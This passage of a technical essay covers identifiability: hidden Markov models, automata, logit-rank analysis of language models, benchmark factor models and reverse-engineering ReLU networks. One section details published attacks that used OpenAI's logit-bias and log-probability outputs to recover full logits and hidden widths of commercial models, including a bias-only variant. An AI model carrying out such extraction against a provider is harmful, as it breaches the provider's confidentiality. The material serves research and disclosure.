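| 1 | 64 | 80 | 76 |
| 2 | 80 | 76 | 65 |

The third row is 5/4 times the second minus 3/8 times the first, and the same rule gives every later row from the two before it. The rank is 2, so the observer can conclude that the machine has at least two hidden states.

A second machine does the slow stage first and rings the bell after the quick one. In both machines, the time between bells is the sum of the same two random durations, so the bells have the same distribution. An observer can therefore learn the speeds of both stages from the bells, but not their order. After two silent minutes, the first machine is in its second stage with probability 71% and the second machine with probability 36%, yet both give the same probabilities for everything the observer could hear next.

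David Blackwell and Lambert Koopmans asked in 1957 when two hidden Markov models generate the same process, and Ito, Amari and Kobayashi published a complete test in 1992. The rank is a lower bound on the number of hidden states, but the smallest model can have more states than the rank because its probabilities must be nonnegative. Some processes of finite rank have no hidden Markov model with finitely many states.

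A deterministic automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, and its next state depends only on its current state and the symbol. At the end it accepts or rejects the string. Work by Edward Moore in 1956, and by John Myhill and Anil Nerode soon after, showed that the set of strings an automaton accepts determines the smallest machine that accepts exactly those strings, which is unique except for the names of its states. Two strings belong to the same class if adding the same continuation to both never makes the machine accept one and reject the other. The smallest machine has one state per class.

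For example, a machine that accepts strings with an even number of 1s needs two states. A four-state machine that counts the 1s modulo 4 and accepts when the count is 0 or 2 gives the same answers. A tester who works out the two-state machine has therefore correctly described what the four-state machine does, but not how many states it has. Moore also proved that, after any finite set of experiments on a machine, some other machine would have given the same results but would differ on a further input. This problem disappears if the tester knows an upper limit on the number of states.

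Each silent minute of the bell-ringing machine raises the probability of a bell in the next minute, from 0 to 12.5%, then 17.9%, and so on towards 25%. A deterministic generator, whose state depends only on the sounds so far, would therefore need infinitely many states to reproduce this behaviour, whereas a hidden Markov model needs two.

### How logits gave away the width of commercial models

When the reduction in the earlier section collapsed a network to a single arrow from prompt to output, it placed no restriction on the functions. In most language models, however, the last step has a known form. The final hidden layer turns a prompt p into a list of h numbers, g(p), where h is the model's width. A fixed matrix W, with one row per token and h columns, then gives the logits:

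logits = W × g(p).

Every logit vector is a weighted sum of the same h columns of the unembedding matrix, where h is the model's width. A matrix of logit vectors from many prompts therefore has rank at most h, and its rank will almost always equal h once there are more than h varied prompts. This is a strong restriction, because widths are typically a few thousand, while GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens.

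In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used the rank of the outputs to measure the width of models they could reach only through a paid interface. Rounding errors give any matrix of outputs full rank, so they looked for the point where the singular values suddenly drop. Their estimate was within one of the true width for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768, because the model's outputs use only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

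No commercial service returned full logits, but OpenAI's API returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. Adding a large bias to four tokens brings them into the top five, alongside the token that was already most likely. Subtracting the unbiased token's log probability and the bias from a biased token's log probability gives the difference between the two tokens' original logits. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary gives the full logit vector, except for an added constant that doesn't matter.

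| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 |

OpenAI confirmed that all five numbers were exactly right and asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the last two.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, developed much the same method at the same time and published an estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo. Using nearly 6,000 outputs, they found the drop in singular values between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and corrupted outputs can only raise the rank. The second reason is sound, but the first is weaker, since babbage-002 has a width of 1,536 and some Llama models have widths of 5,120 and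 6,656. They also suggested that the model had around 7 billion active parameters, like most known models of width 4,096. This estimate relies only on convention, because the rank of the logits does not reveal the number of layers.

The same data also determine the matrix W up to multiplication by an invertible h × h matrix G. For any such G, a model with the matrix W × G and the hidden values G⁻¹ × g(p) produces exactly the same logits. Carlini and colleagues recovered W to this extent for ada and babbage. They saw no way to extend the attack to earlier layers, which are nonlinear.

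Even the measured width can be wrong if the provider disguises it. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide by adding extra columns to W and feeding them random noise too small to affect the predictions much. A provider could also put a nonlinear step after the last hidden layer, which would remove the limit on the rank.

The space that the logits occupy also identifies the model that produced them. Finlayson and colleagues took an output from one training checkpoint of Pythia-70m, a small open model, and found that it lay in the space of that checkpoint but not in those of the checkpoints before and after it. If a service's logits change while the space stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. The test can detect a change in the last layer, but it doesn't show how that change affects the model's behaviour.

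### What commercial services return now

Carlini and colleagues told the providers before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces. OpenAI made its change on 3 or 4 March 2024, according to two threads on its developer forum, *Logit_bias does not work now* and *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*. The bias still affected which token the model chose, but no longer altered the log probabilities that the service returned. Users could see the top 20 tokens instead of the top five, but could no longer use the bias to move an unlikely token into that list.

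In principle, an observer can recover the model's full outputs using only the bias, without log probabilities. The observer raises a token's bias until the model outputs that token, and the bias needed gives the token's logit relative to the top token. The best version of this attack took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when log probabilities were available. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs from a service that doesn't let users set a bias.

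Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, reveal even less. A user in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* writes that OpenAI has returned no log probabilities for such models since o1-preview, and *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message to the same effect for the GPT-5 series. However, the user who started the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* got log probabilities from both models with reasoning switched off.

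Even a short list of log probabilities can reveal details of how a model runs. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues looked for a constant that would turn all 20 log probabilities back into numbers that a given format can represent exactly. They found that GPT-4 stored its logits in a 32-bit format, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit one. To measure the rank of the full logits, researchers now mostly have to use open-weight models.

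### The extended logit matrix

The width of the last layer limits the rank of the next-token logits, but it does little to limit the rank for longer continuations. Suppose a model reads ten binary digits, then ten more, and then answers "yes" or "no". It favours "yes" if the second ten repeat the first, and otherwise gives both answers a logit of zero. Its answer logits are always a multiple of one vector, so a last layer of width 1 would be enough. But if the "yes" logits are put in a matrix with a row for each of the 1,024 possible first halves and a column for each second half, the nonzero entries are exactly those on the diagonal, so the rank is 1,024.

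*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) measured the rank of matrices like this one for real models. Its extended logit matrix has a row for each history h, the text so far, and a column for each pair of a future f and a possible next token z. Each entry is the logit of z after h followed by f, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. If the matrix included all possible futures, a single row would contain everything needed to write continuations of its history.

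The full matrix is too large to compute, so they computed only a sample of it. For the main experiment they took about 20,000 random excerpts from Wikipedia and used the beginnings of half of them as histories and the ends of the other half as futures. A typical entry therefore comes from the beginning of one excerpt followed by the end of an unrelated one. They kept only the 50 most likely tokens after each future, which still left a matrix with about 10,000 rows and 500,000 columns.

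For OLMo-7b, an open model, the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−0.536). The singular values of four other models, OLMo-1b, Llama-1b, Gemma-1b and Mamba-1.4b, also followed power laws, mostly with decay exponents slightly above 1/2.

The squared error of the best rank-r approximation is the sum of the squares of the singular values it omits. If the ith singular value falls faster than 1/√i (an exponent above 1/2), this sum stays bounded however large the matrix gets, so one fixed rank achieves a given relative error at every size. If the singular values fall more slowly, the rank has to grow in proportion to the matrix. Golowich and colleagues found almost the same power law in smaller pieces of the matrix, and they expect it to hold for larger ones too.

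The fitted exponent of 0.536 is only slightly above 0.5, below which this conclusion would reverse, and it reportedly tends to decrease slightly as the matrix grows. A fixed rank can also be enormous. With this exponent, the relative error of a rank-r approximation to a very large matrix falls as r^(−0.036), so halving the error would require a rank roughly 200 million times higher. "Approximately low rank" here means that the singular values decay much faster than chance would produce, not that a few hundred dimensions capture nearly everything.

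Training produces at least part of the decay. Before training, OLMo-1b had an exponent of about 0.374, on the other side of the threshold, and the error in its predictions followed no consistent power law. As training began, the error of a low-rank approximation dropped sharply, then rose slowly towards its final value. The model was therefore easiest to compress early in pretraining, and Golowich and colleagues leave the reason as an open question.

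The comparison with an untrained model matters because a neat curve alone can be weak evidence about a model. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) examines a different regularity, how a prompt's logits decline when sorted from highest to lowest. A simple formula fitted the logits better as more of the sorted list was included, but its fit to random numbers improved in the same way.

### A simpler model with the same outputs

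For exact low rank, Golowich and colleagues prove an equivalence with a type of generator called an input-switched affine network. Its hidden state x is a list of d numbers, and each step has two parts:

1. It draws the next token from softmax(B × x), where B is a fixed matrix.
2. It replaces x with A × x, where the matrix A depends on the token it has just drawn.

In the theorem's version of the network, A and B can also differ from one position in the text to the next. A language model over texts of a fixed length has the same distribution as such a network with d hidden numbers exactly when the extended logit matrix has rank at most d for every division of the text into history and future.

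The argument is similar to the one for hidden Markov models. If the rank is d, the row of any history is a weighted sum of the rows of d basis histories. These d weights can serve as the hidden state, since the logits for every future depend on them linearly. Adding a token to the history selects the columns whose futures begin with that token. The row of each basis history extended by the token is a weighted sum of the rows of the basis histories for the next position, so the new weights are a linear function of the old ones.

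The choice of basis histories is arbitrary, and any other basis gives a different network with the same outputs. Unlike the probabilities of hidden Markov states, the weights can be negative.

A low-rank description can be easier to learn than the model it came from. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) prove that if a model's logit matrix is close enough to low rank, an algorithm can build a generator whose distribution over texts is close to the model's. The algorithm needs to be able to query the full next-token logits after any text, and its running time and number of queries grow only polynomially with the rank, vocabulary size and text length. Samples alone would not be enough, because even models of logit rank 2 can encode noisy parity (the XOR of an unknown set of bits, with occasional errors), which researchers widely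 believe is intractable to learn from samples.

The theorem requires an approximation error that falls as a large power of 1/d, where d is the rank. In OLMo2-1b, with 4,000 histories and futures that the model generated, the average error fell only as about 1/d^0.1, so halving it would take a rank about 1,000 times higher. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't yet cover the models that motivated it. A simplified version of the algorithm did learn a rank-4,000 imitation of TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, and the imitation writes readable but clumsy sentences.

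If the guarantee did apply to a large commercial model, the observer would have a generator that behaves almost identically to the model on average, though it could still differ on rare prompts. The generator would work differently inside, because it updates its state by one matrix multiplication per token, while a transformer passes each token through many nonlinear layers that use all the earlier tokens. Finding a rank-d equivalent of a transformer is like finding the two-state equivalent of the machine that counts to four. The result gives the size of one sufficient summary of the past, but doesn't show which layer holds that summary, or whether any layer does.

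### Relations that different models share

If the rows of a matrix outnumber its rank, some of them are weighted sums of others. Each row of an extended logit matrix belongs to a history, so the logits after one history are approximately a fixed weighted sum of the logits after several others, whatever text comes next. In the simplest case, two histories have nearly the same row. For a passage about an airfield in Nigeria, the closest row in the Wikipedia sample belonged to a passage about a Canadian air base.

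Golowich and colleagues compared these relations across models by giving each pair of models the same histories and futures, then measuring the angles between the column spaces of their low-rank approximations. These spaces would coincide if two models had exactly the same relations between histories. The overlap was far greater than for random spaces in every pair of trained models, but only slightly greater when one of the pair was the untrained OLMo-1b.

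The five trained models differ in size and developer, and Mamba doesn't use attention, the operation by which transformers combine information from different tokens. Their architecture is therefore unlikely to explain the relations they share, which an untrained network mostly lacks. The relations more likely come from the text. Two passages about airfields have similar continuations, so any model that predicts text well has to treat them similarly. Some of the shared relations could also come from overlapping training data, and those would reflect the corpora more than language in general.

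The relations also hold when the futures change, so they are not an artefact of one set of continuations. When Golowich and colleagues shuffled all the tokens among the futures, turning them into nonsense, the space for OLMo-1b still overlapped strongly with the original. This result doesn't help locate the relations in the network, because the shuffled futures are still only inputs.

Agreement between models reveals little about how a particular network computes, because a property that all good predictors share cannot distinguish one predictor's mechanism from another's. Differences between models would be more informative, but they would still be differences in behaviour, each compatible with many mechanisms.

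### Identifying the modules behind written reasoning

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest positive claim about recovering latent structure from text. A reasoning trace is the text of a worked solution. In the paper's model, a hierarchy of latent choices lies between the problem and the trace. Some choices select a skill, such as substituting one expression into another. Others select a "routing mechanism", which determines which earlier result the skill will use.

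On this view, each higher-level choice summarises the steps below it, so the arrows in the graph run upwards, from the text to the choices. A strategy such as "factorise" is present only if the lines of the solution fit together in the right way. Conditioning on the strategy makes those lines dependent, because the strategy is a collider, a common effect of the lines.

Their theorem states that the distribution of traces, given the problem, determines the latent choices and the links between them, up to relabelling. It requires all of the following:

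- The distribution is faithful to the graph, both in its independences and in its constraints on nonnegative rank. Kong and colleagues call the second requirement rank faithfulness.
- Only some combinations of lower-level steps ever occur.
- Each latent choice is a deterministic function of the steps below it, and makes no finer distinctions than prediction requires.
- Each latent choice has a local cue, which is a lower-level variable that feeds into that choice and no other. The cue has more possible values than the choice, and the rest of the trace varies enough for a low rank to be noticeable.
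- Two arrangements of the lower-level steps count as the same latent state exactly when they have the same observable consequences.
- No two latent variables have the same neighbours, and none of them is split more finely than necessary.

For example, after 2(x + 3) = 14, a solution might continue with x + 3 = 7 or with 2x + 6 = 14. The second line shows whether the writer divided or expanded first, and the later steps depend on that choice.

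The proof starts with such a cue and flattens the table into a matrix of the cue against the rest of the trace, holding fixed the other variables that feed into the same latent choice. The remaining dependence passes through that choice, so the matrix's nonnegative rank is at most the choice's number of states, which is lower than the cue's number of values. This low rank shows where the latent choices are and which variables feed into them. The proof then groups the configurations that lead to the same predictions about the rest of the trace, and each group is one latent state. The recovered choices are functions of the text, so they can serve as observed variables in the next round, and the procedure works up the hierarchy one level at a time.

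Requiring local cues is demanding, much like requiring pure children, because one word in ordinary prose often depends on several choices at once, such as the method, the notation and the reader's level. Uniqueness also holds only among models that satisfy all these conditions, so a model that violates one may produce the same traces from different latent choices.

The distribution of traces must also be complete. Kong and colleagues prove a result about hidden support, meaning valid solutions that the data never include. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example solutions, often uses just one standard solution per problem. A process that produced only the kinds of solution in the training data, in their original proportions, would yield exactly the same training data as the true process, but it would give the missing solutions no probability. If the included solutions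 account for 60% of the true process's probability on average, the absolute differences between the two distributions add up to 0.8, out of a possible 2. A step that occurs only in the missing solutions might separate two modules that otherwise always appear together, and no amount of the same training data would show it.

Reinforcement learning can make up for some of this, because the model generates its own solutions and is rewarded for correct ones. Kong and colleagues prove that a step becomes more common among the rewarded solutions if the model already takes it sometimes and if solutions that include it succeed more often. In one experiment, they trained a model on three-step string puzzles and tested it on unseen four-step ones. Accuracy was 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 14.8% with reinforcement learning on single steps, and 42.6% with reinforcement learning on three-step puzzles.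 The model had learned to recombine steps, but the experiment doesn't test the identification theorem, since a model could improve in this way without containing a separate component for each skill.

The theorem concerns the process that generates the traces. If people wrote the solutions, the modules describe regularities in how those solutions fit together. If a language model wrote them, the modules describe the distribution of that model's written solutions, whether or not the writing reports the computation behind it. The theorem does not use a network's weights or activations as data in either case. *Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which presents an earlier version of the theory, states that its target is "the true latent variables of the data-generating process". To connect these variables to a network, the paper imposes sparsity on the network's internal representations,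 which requires white-box access.

A network could reproduce the distribution of traces perfectly with one component per module, with components that each serve many modules, or with an enormous lookup table. The distribution is the same in each case, so applying the theorem would recover the same modules from all three networks.

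## Inferring a graph of capabilities from benchmark scores

The tables in the previous section described one model at a time. Evaluators who compare many models use a table of scores with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They often explain the scores by a few hidden capabilities, so in the graph the capabilities are latent variables and the scores are their observed children.

The standard tool is the factor model, which Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes as

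x = L × f + e.

Here x lists a model's benchmark scores, f lists its capabilities (the factors), and e is separate noise for each benchmark. The matrix L is the same for every model and holds the loadings, which measure how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor. If the scores are standardised and the factors are uncorrelated with variance 1, we get the correlation between two benchmarks by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding the products.

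### Three sets of factors for the same correlations

Suppose two maths benchmarks correlate at 0.58, as do two language benchmarks, and each maths benchmark correlates at 0.40 with each language benchmark. Each of the following sets of factors gives exactly these correlations.

| Factors | Loadings of each maths benchmark | Loadings of each language benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, and a tilt towards maths | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.70 and −0.30 |
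| Two independent abilities that every benchmark uses | 0.71 and 0.28 | 0.28 and 0.71 |
| Maths ability and language ability, which correlate at 0.69 | 0.76 and 0 | 0 and 0.76 |

The second set is the first one rotated by 45 degrees, and the third is another mixture of the same two factors. If everything is normally distributed, we can't distinguish such mixtures even with more data, just as we can't distinguish the rotated causes in linear models. We also can't tell which of the two abilities in the third set influences the other, if either does.

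Analysts choose among these sets by convention. Principal component analysis takes the combination of scores that varies most, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with it, and so on. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used this method and found one large component and a second of borderline significance. The second, "Claudiness", seemed to correspond to being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and maths. As the post notes, the method guarantees that the second component is uncorrelated with the first. We therefore can't conclude that Claudiness develops independently of general capability.

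### The general factor in model scores

Nearly every recent study finds one dominant factor in benchmark scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compares this factor to Spearman's general intelligence and cites an earlier analysis by Ilić and Gignac that covered many more models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used standard benchmarks, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested creativity.

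| Study | Models | Measures | Variance that the first factor explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 domains of creativity | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |

In people, the first factor typically explains 40–60% of the variance. The creativity factor remained after the study statistically removed fluid reasoning, and it then explained 76.8% of the variance. Some studies keep more factors. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, but up to three explained more than they would in random data.

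When one factor dominates benchmark scores, narrower capabilities are harder to establish. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), part of the evidence for construct validity is that a test's results correlate with the results of tests of similar things, and only with those. If a maths benchmark correlates as well with a geography quiz as with another maths benchmark, we have no evidence for a separate maths capability.

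The dominant factor may also not be a capability. Kearns argues that it is often a proxy for model size. In a study of 29 models by Burnell and co-authors, the factor that explained the most variance had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count. The evidence from Ilić and Gignac is weaker, since size explained only 25% of the variance in their general factor. Kearns's model lets size influence the capabilities and the capabilities influence the scores. It has no dominant factor and predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than existing approaches based on scaling laws.

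Language models are also not independent subjects, whereas people taking a test roughly are. Krakauer points out that they train on overlapping text, that developers optimise them for known benchmarks, and that later models are better at nearly everything. Many are also fine-tuned variants of the same pretrained base model. Suppose half the models on a leaderboard come from a small base model and average 30 on every benchmark, while the other half come from a large one and average 70. Within each half, scores on different benchmarks vary independently, with a standard deviation of 5. Across the whole leaderboard, any two benchmarks then correlate at 400/425 = 0.94, although the variants of either base model show no general factor. Adding a thousand more variants would make the estimate of this correlation more precise but no more informative about capabilities.

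Krakauer reports that the first factor's share of the variance fell from 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among four later ones. This might be a sign of specialisation, but four models are too few to establish that. Their scores can have at most three components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random.

### A capability graph for the Open LLM Leaderboard

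Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, use the base models instead of treating them as a nuisance. Their data are the scores of 4,576 models on six benchmarks, taken from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Three components explain about 97% of the variance. They could identify the base model for 3,360 entries, and they analysed the variants of each common base model separately. For five of the eight most common base models, the three main components span nearly the same space.

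For the variants of base model k, they assume that

z = Aₖ × z + noise and x = G × z,

where z lists three capabilities and x the six scores. The matrix Aₖ holds the weights of the arrows between capabilities. These weights can differ between base models, but the graph and the loadings G can't. The method has three steps.

1. It applies independent component analysis to the variants of each base model. This finds the independent sources of variation and so removes the freedom to rotate.
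2. It compares the base models to work out the capabilities. The first capability depends only on its own source, so the combination of scores that gives this source must be the same for every base model, apart from scale. The second source is the second capability minus some multiple of the first, so its combinations can differ between base models only by multiples of the first capability. The same reasoning gives the third.
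3. The order of the sources is unknown, so the method tries every order for every base model and keeps the best fit.

With unlimited data, this identifies the model if the sources are independent, have different distributions and are not normally distributed, and if there are at least as many base models as capabilities, with sufficiently different weights. Each capability is still identified only up to adding multiples of the earlier ones. Jin and colleagues chose these multiples to match each capability to one benchmark as closely as possible.

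The first capability, called "general", best matches BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. The second matches IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about things like format and length. The third is almost identical to the score on MATH Level 5, a set of hard maths problems.

| Base model | General → instructions | General → maths | Instructions → maths |
|---|---|---|---|
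| Llama-3-8B | 2.76 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.52 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.00 | −0.20 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.70 | −0.22 | 0.54 |

According to these weights, general ability improves maths mainly by improving instruction following. However, the capability labels are only approximate. The "instruction-following" capability is a weighted sum of scores, with weights of 0.93 on IFEval and 0.77 on MATH, so it already includes much of the MATH score it is supposed to influence.

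The fit is good by one measure and moderate by another. The sources should be independent, and on average at most 4% of a source's variance comes from the other sources. But the recovered model reproduces the matrices from the first step with errors of 16–23%. Jin and colleagues left out the fifth base model, Qwen2-7B, because the fit was better without it, so the 4% is partly a result of selection. On the variants of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the fitted relation between the second capability and the benchmarks did worse than guessing the average.

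When they added two more base models, the first capability changed into a trade-off between general and specialised skills. The arrow from instruction following to maths remained, but its weight for the two Llama models fell by more than half. They also tried the method on the maths subjects in MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. The first capability there was close to college maths, and elementary and high-school maths came after it, an order they call counterintuitive.

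### Testing an arrow by fine-tuning

An arrow from one capability to another implies that improving the first will improve the second. To test this, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on IFEval's own prompts, with answers written by GPT-4. The last column of the table is a rough prediction that treats the IFEval score as the instruction-following capability and multiplies its rise by the arrow's weight.

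| Base model | IFEval before and after | MATH before and after | Rise in MATH | Rise that the weight implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12%, 50% | 5%, 5% | 0 points | 10 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33%, 50% | 23%, 28% | 5 points | 10 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36%, 55% | 29%, 32% | 3 points | 10 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16%, 63% | 13%, 12% | −1 point | not in the graph |

Jin and colleagues see these results as support for the arrow. The results for the two Qwen models support its direction, but those for Llama-3-8B don't, and all three rises are at most half of what the weights imply. The "instruct" versions on the leaderboard improved more at maths, but their training may well have included maths. The experiment is also a weak test in both directions, because training on a benchmark's own prompts can raise the score without improving the capability behind it.

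The other arrows are untested, because fine-tuning on BBH barely raised the BBH score and because Jin and colleagues know of no way to improve maths without affecting the other two capabilities.

### The same scores without a common cause

Rotation changes the factors but keeps the assumption that hidden factors cause the scores. Psychometricians have shown that correlated scores may not need a hidden cause. For example, suppose each model passes or fails each of three benchmarks. A model passes all three with probability 2/7, fails all three with probability 2/7, and gets each of the six mixed results with probability 1/14. At least three mechanisms produce exactly this distribution.

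- **A common cause:** Half the models are strong and half are weak. A strong model passes each benchmark with probability 0.83 and a weak one with probability 0.17, independently each time.
- **A network:** There is no hidden ability, but the three skills support one another. During training, a model repeatedly gains and loses skills. Each time a skill is up for revision, the model ends up with it with probability 0.8 if it has both other skills, 0.5 if it has one and 0.2 if it has neither.
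- **A common effect:** Each model passes each benchmark with probability 1/2, independently. The leaderboard lists every model whose three results agree, but only a quarter of the rest.

Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, prove this equivalence for any number of pass-or-fail items. Let xᵢ be +1 for a pass and −1 for a fail, and let s be the sum of all the xᵢ. In the simplest network, where all items influence one another equally, the probability of a set of results is proportional to exp(Σ δᵢxᵢ + s²), where δᵢ says how easy item i is. The proof replaces the square with an integral:

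exp(s²) = (1/√π) ∫ exp(2sθ − θ²) dθ.

Inside the integral, s is no longer squared, so the expression splits into one factor per item. The items are therefore independent given θ, as a common cause requires. The original formula also describes independent items that we record only when a common effect occurs, if the probability of that effect is proportional to exp(s²). Kruis and Maris extend the proof to networks in which each pair of items has its own strength of influence, which may require several latent variables or several common effects.

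For benchmarks, a common effect is the least plausible of the three explanations. Developers may release only models with good overall results, but selecting for a high total tends to make independent scores negatively correlated. The selection would have to favour models that are bad at everything, as well as models that are good at everything, to produce positive correlations.

*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) proposes that human abilities correlate because they help one another grow, as language and reasoning do. In this "mutualism" model, each ability settles at its own limit plus a contribution from the others. Suppose there are five abilities with independent limits of equal variance, and each ability gains 0.1 times the sum of the other four. Every pair then correlates at 0.32, and a single factor with loadings of 0.57 implies the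 same correlations. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) states the general result that equal interactions and a single factor with equal loadings imply the same covariance matrix.

Another, older explanation for correlated test scores is that any two tests share some of the basic processes they draw on. If there are 100 independent processes and each benchmark depends equally on a random 50 of them, two benchmarks share about 25 and correlate at about 0.5. A factor analysis would then find one general factor, even though the scores have 100 separate causes.

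Data on change over time can help decide between these explanations. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* studied 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People who started with better vocabulary gained more in reasoning, and vice versa. Mutualism predicts this pattern, but a single general factor doesn't. Researchers could look for the same pattern in language models by testing them repeatedly during training. But the leaderboard mostly shows finished models, and Jin and colleagues' method can't find mutual support because it allows only graphs without loops.

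### Differences between models and parts of a model

Even a correct capability graph would describe how models in a population differ, which need not match the structure inside any one model. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues argue similarly that a general factor in people's test scores does not imply a general intelligence module in the brain. For language models, we can imagine a population of lookup tables that have each memorised the answers to a random share of all benchmark questions. Tables with more storage score higher on every benchmark, so a factor analysis finds a strong general factor, even though no table contains a general ability or anything else that its answers on different benchmarks have in common.

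Conversely, a real part of a network can fail to appear as a factor. If every model in a population contained the same perfect routine for addition, all of them would get full marks on an addition benchmark. The scores wouldn't vary, so the routine would not appear as a factor.

Many people who use factor models would accept all this but say they don't need the factors to be parts of a network. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) calls its analogy between language models and test-takers "mathematical (rather than cognitive)". Factors understood this way can be useful for prediction. Kearns describes work by Ruan and co-authors, who reduced the scores of 77 models to three components and used weaker models to forecast how stronger ones would do on complex tasks. Their forecasts were better than those based on computing power or parameter count. Jin and colleagues filled in missing scores for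 variants of Qwen2.5-14B more accurately when they used only variants of that base model. In one test, the typical error fell from 12.4 points to 7.0.

This reply is right about prediction, at least while new models resemble the old ones. But a developer deciding how to train a model needs to know what a change will do, and several graphs that imply different effects can fit the same scores. Fine-tuning experiments can measure the effect without anyone looking inside the network, just as a drug trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows how. The results may hold only for some base models, though. On Jin and colleagues' own figures, training Llama-3-8B to follow instructions would not have improved its maths.

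## Neural networks with the same outputs and different internal computations

When we reduced a network to a single arrow from prompt to output in the earlier section, we assumed the hidden units could apply any function. Real units apply a fixed formula, so for some kinds of network, anyone who knew the output for every possible input could work out all the weights.

### When the function determines the weights

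A unit in a feed-forward network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. Two common activation functions are tanh, an S-shaped curve, and ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

Some changes to the weights never affect the function. We can swap two units in the same layer, as long as their weights move with them. In a ReLU network, we can also double a unit's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights. In a tanh network, we can flip the signs of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights. These changes are relabellings, so the theorems recover the weights only up to such changes.

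Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that the function determines the weights of a tanh network with one hidden layer and no redundant units. Charles Fefferman extended this to deep tanh networks in 1994. According to *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021), Fefferman's result requires only a few conditions that almost all weights satisfy, and under these conditions the function also determines the number and size of the layers.

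The results for ReLU networks are weaker. Phuong and Lampert showed in 2020 that some settings of the weights are identifiable when the layers never get wider from input to output. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that every architecture with at least two inputs and two units per hidden layer has identifiable settings, and that these stay identifiable after any small enough change. This doesn't mean that almost all settings are identifiable. If a unit in the second layer has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, it always outputs 0, because its inputs come from ReLU units, which never output a negative number. Changing those weights to other negative values doesn't change the network's outputs.

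### How kinks expose the units of a ReLU network

Take a network with one input and two hidden units:

f(x) = 2 × ReLU(x − 1) − 3 × ReLU(x − 4).

The network's output is constant up to x = 1, rises with slope 2 up to x = 4, and then falls with slope −1. A unit switches on at each kink, and the change in slope there (+2 at x = 1 and −3 at x = 4) is the unit's incoming weight times its outgoing weight.

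With two inputs, x and y, the kinks form lines. Suppose the first layer computes h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(y), and a unit in the second layer computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), while other units pass h₁ and h₂ on to the output. The first-layer units switch on along the straight lines x = 0 and y = 0. The second-layer unit switches on along y = 1 where x is negative, along x + y = 1 where both inputs are positive, and along x = 1 where y is negative. Its boundary bends exactly where it crosses the boundaries of the first-layer units, and the sharpness of each bend gives the weight between the two units whose boundaries cross there.

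Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, turned this into an algorithm for networks they could only query.

1. It queries points along random lines through the input space and narrows down where the slope changes.
2. It looks for more kinks around each of these points and fits a flat boundary through them.
3. It checks whether the boundary continues straight a long way off. If so, the boundary belongs to a first-layer unit, and its equation gives that unit's weights and bias except for scale and sign.
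4. It follows the other boundaries to see where they bend, which gives the weights of the next layer and the missing signs.

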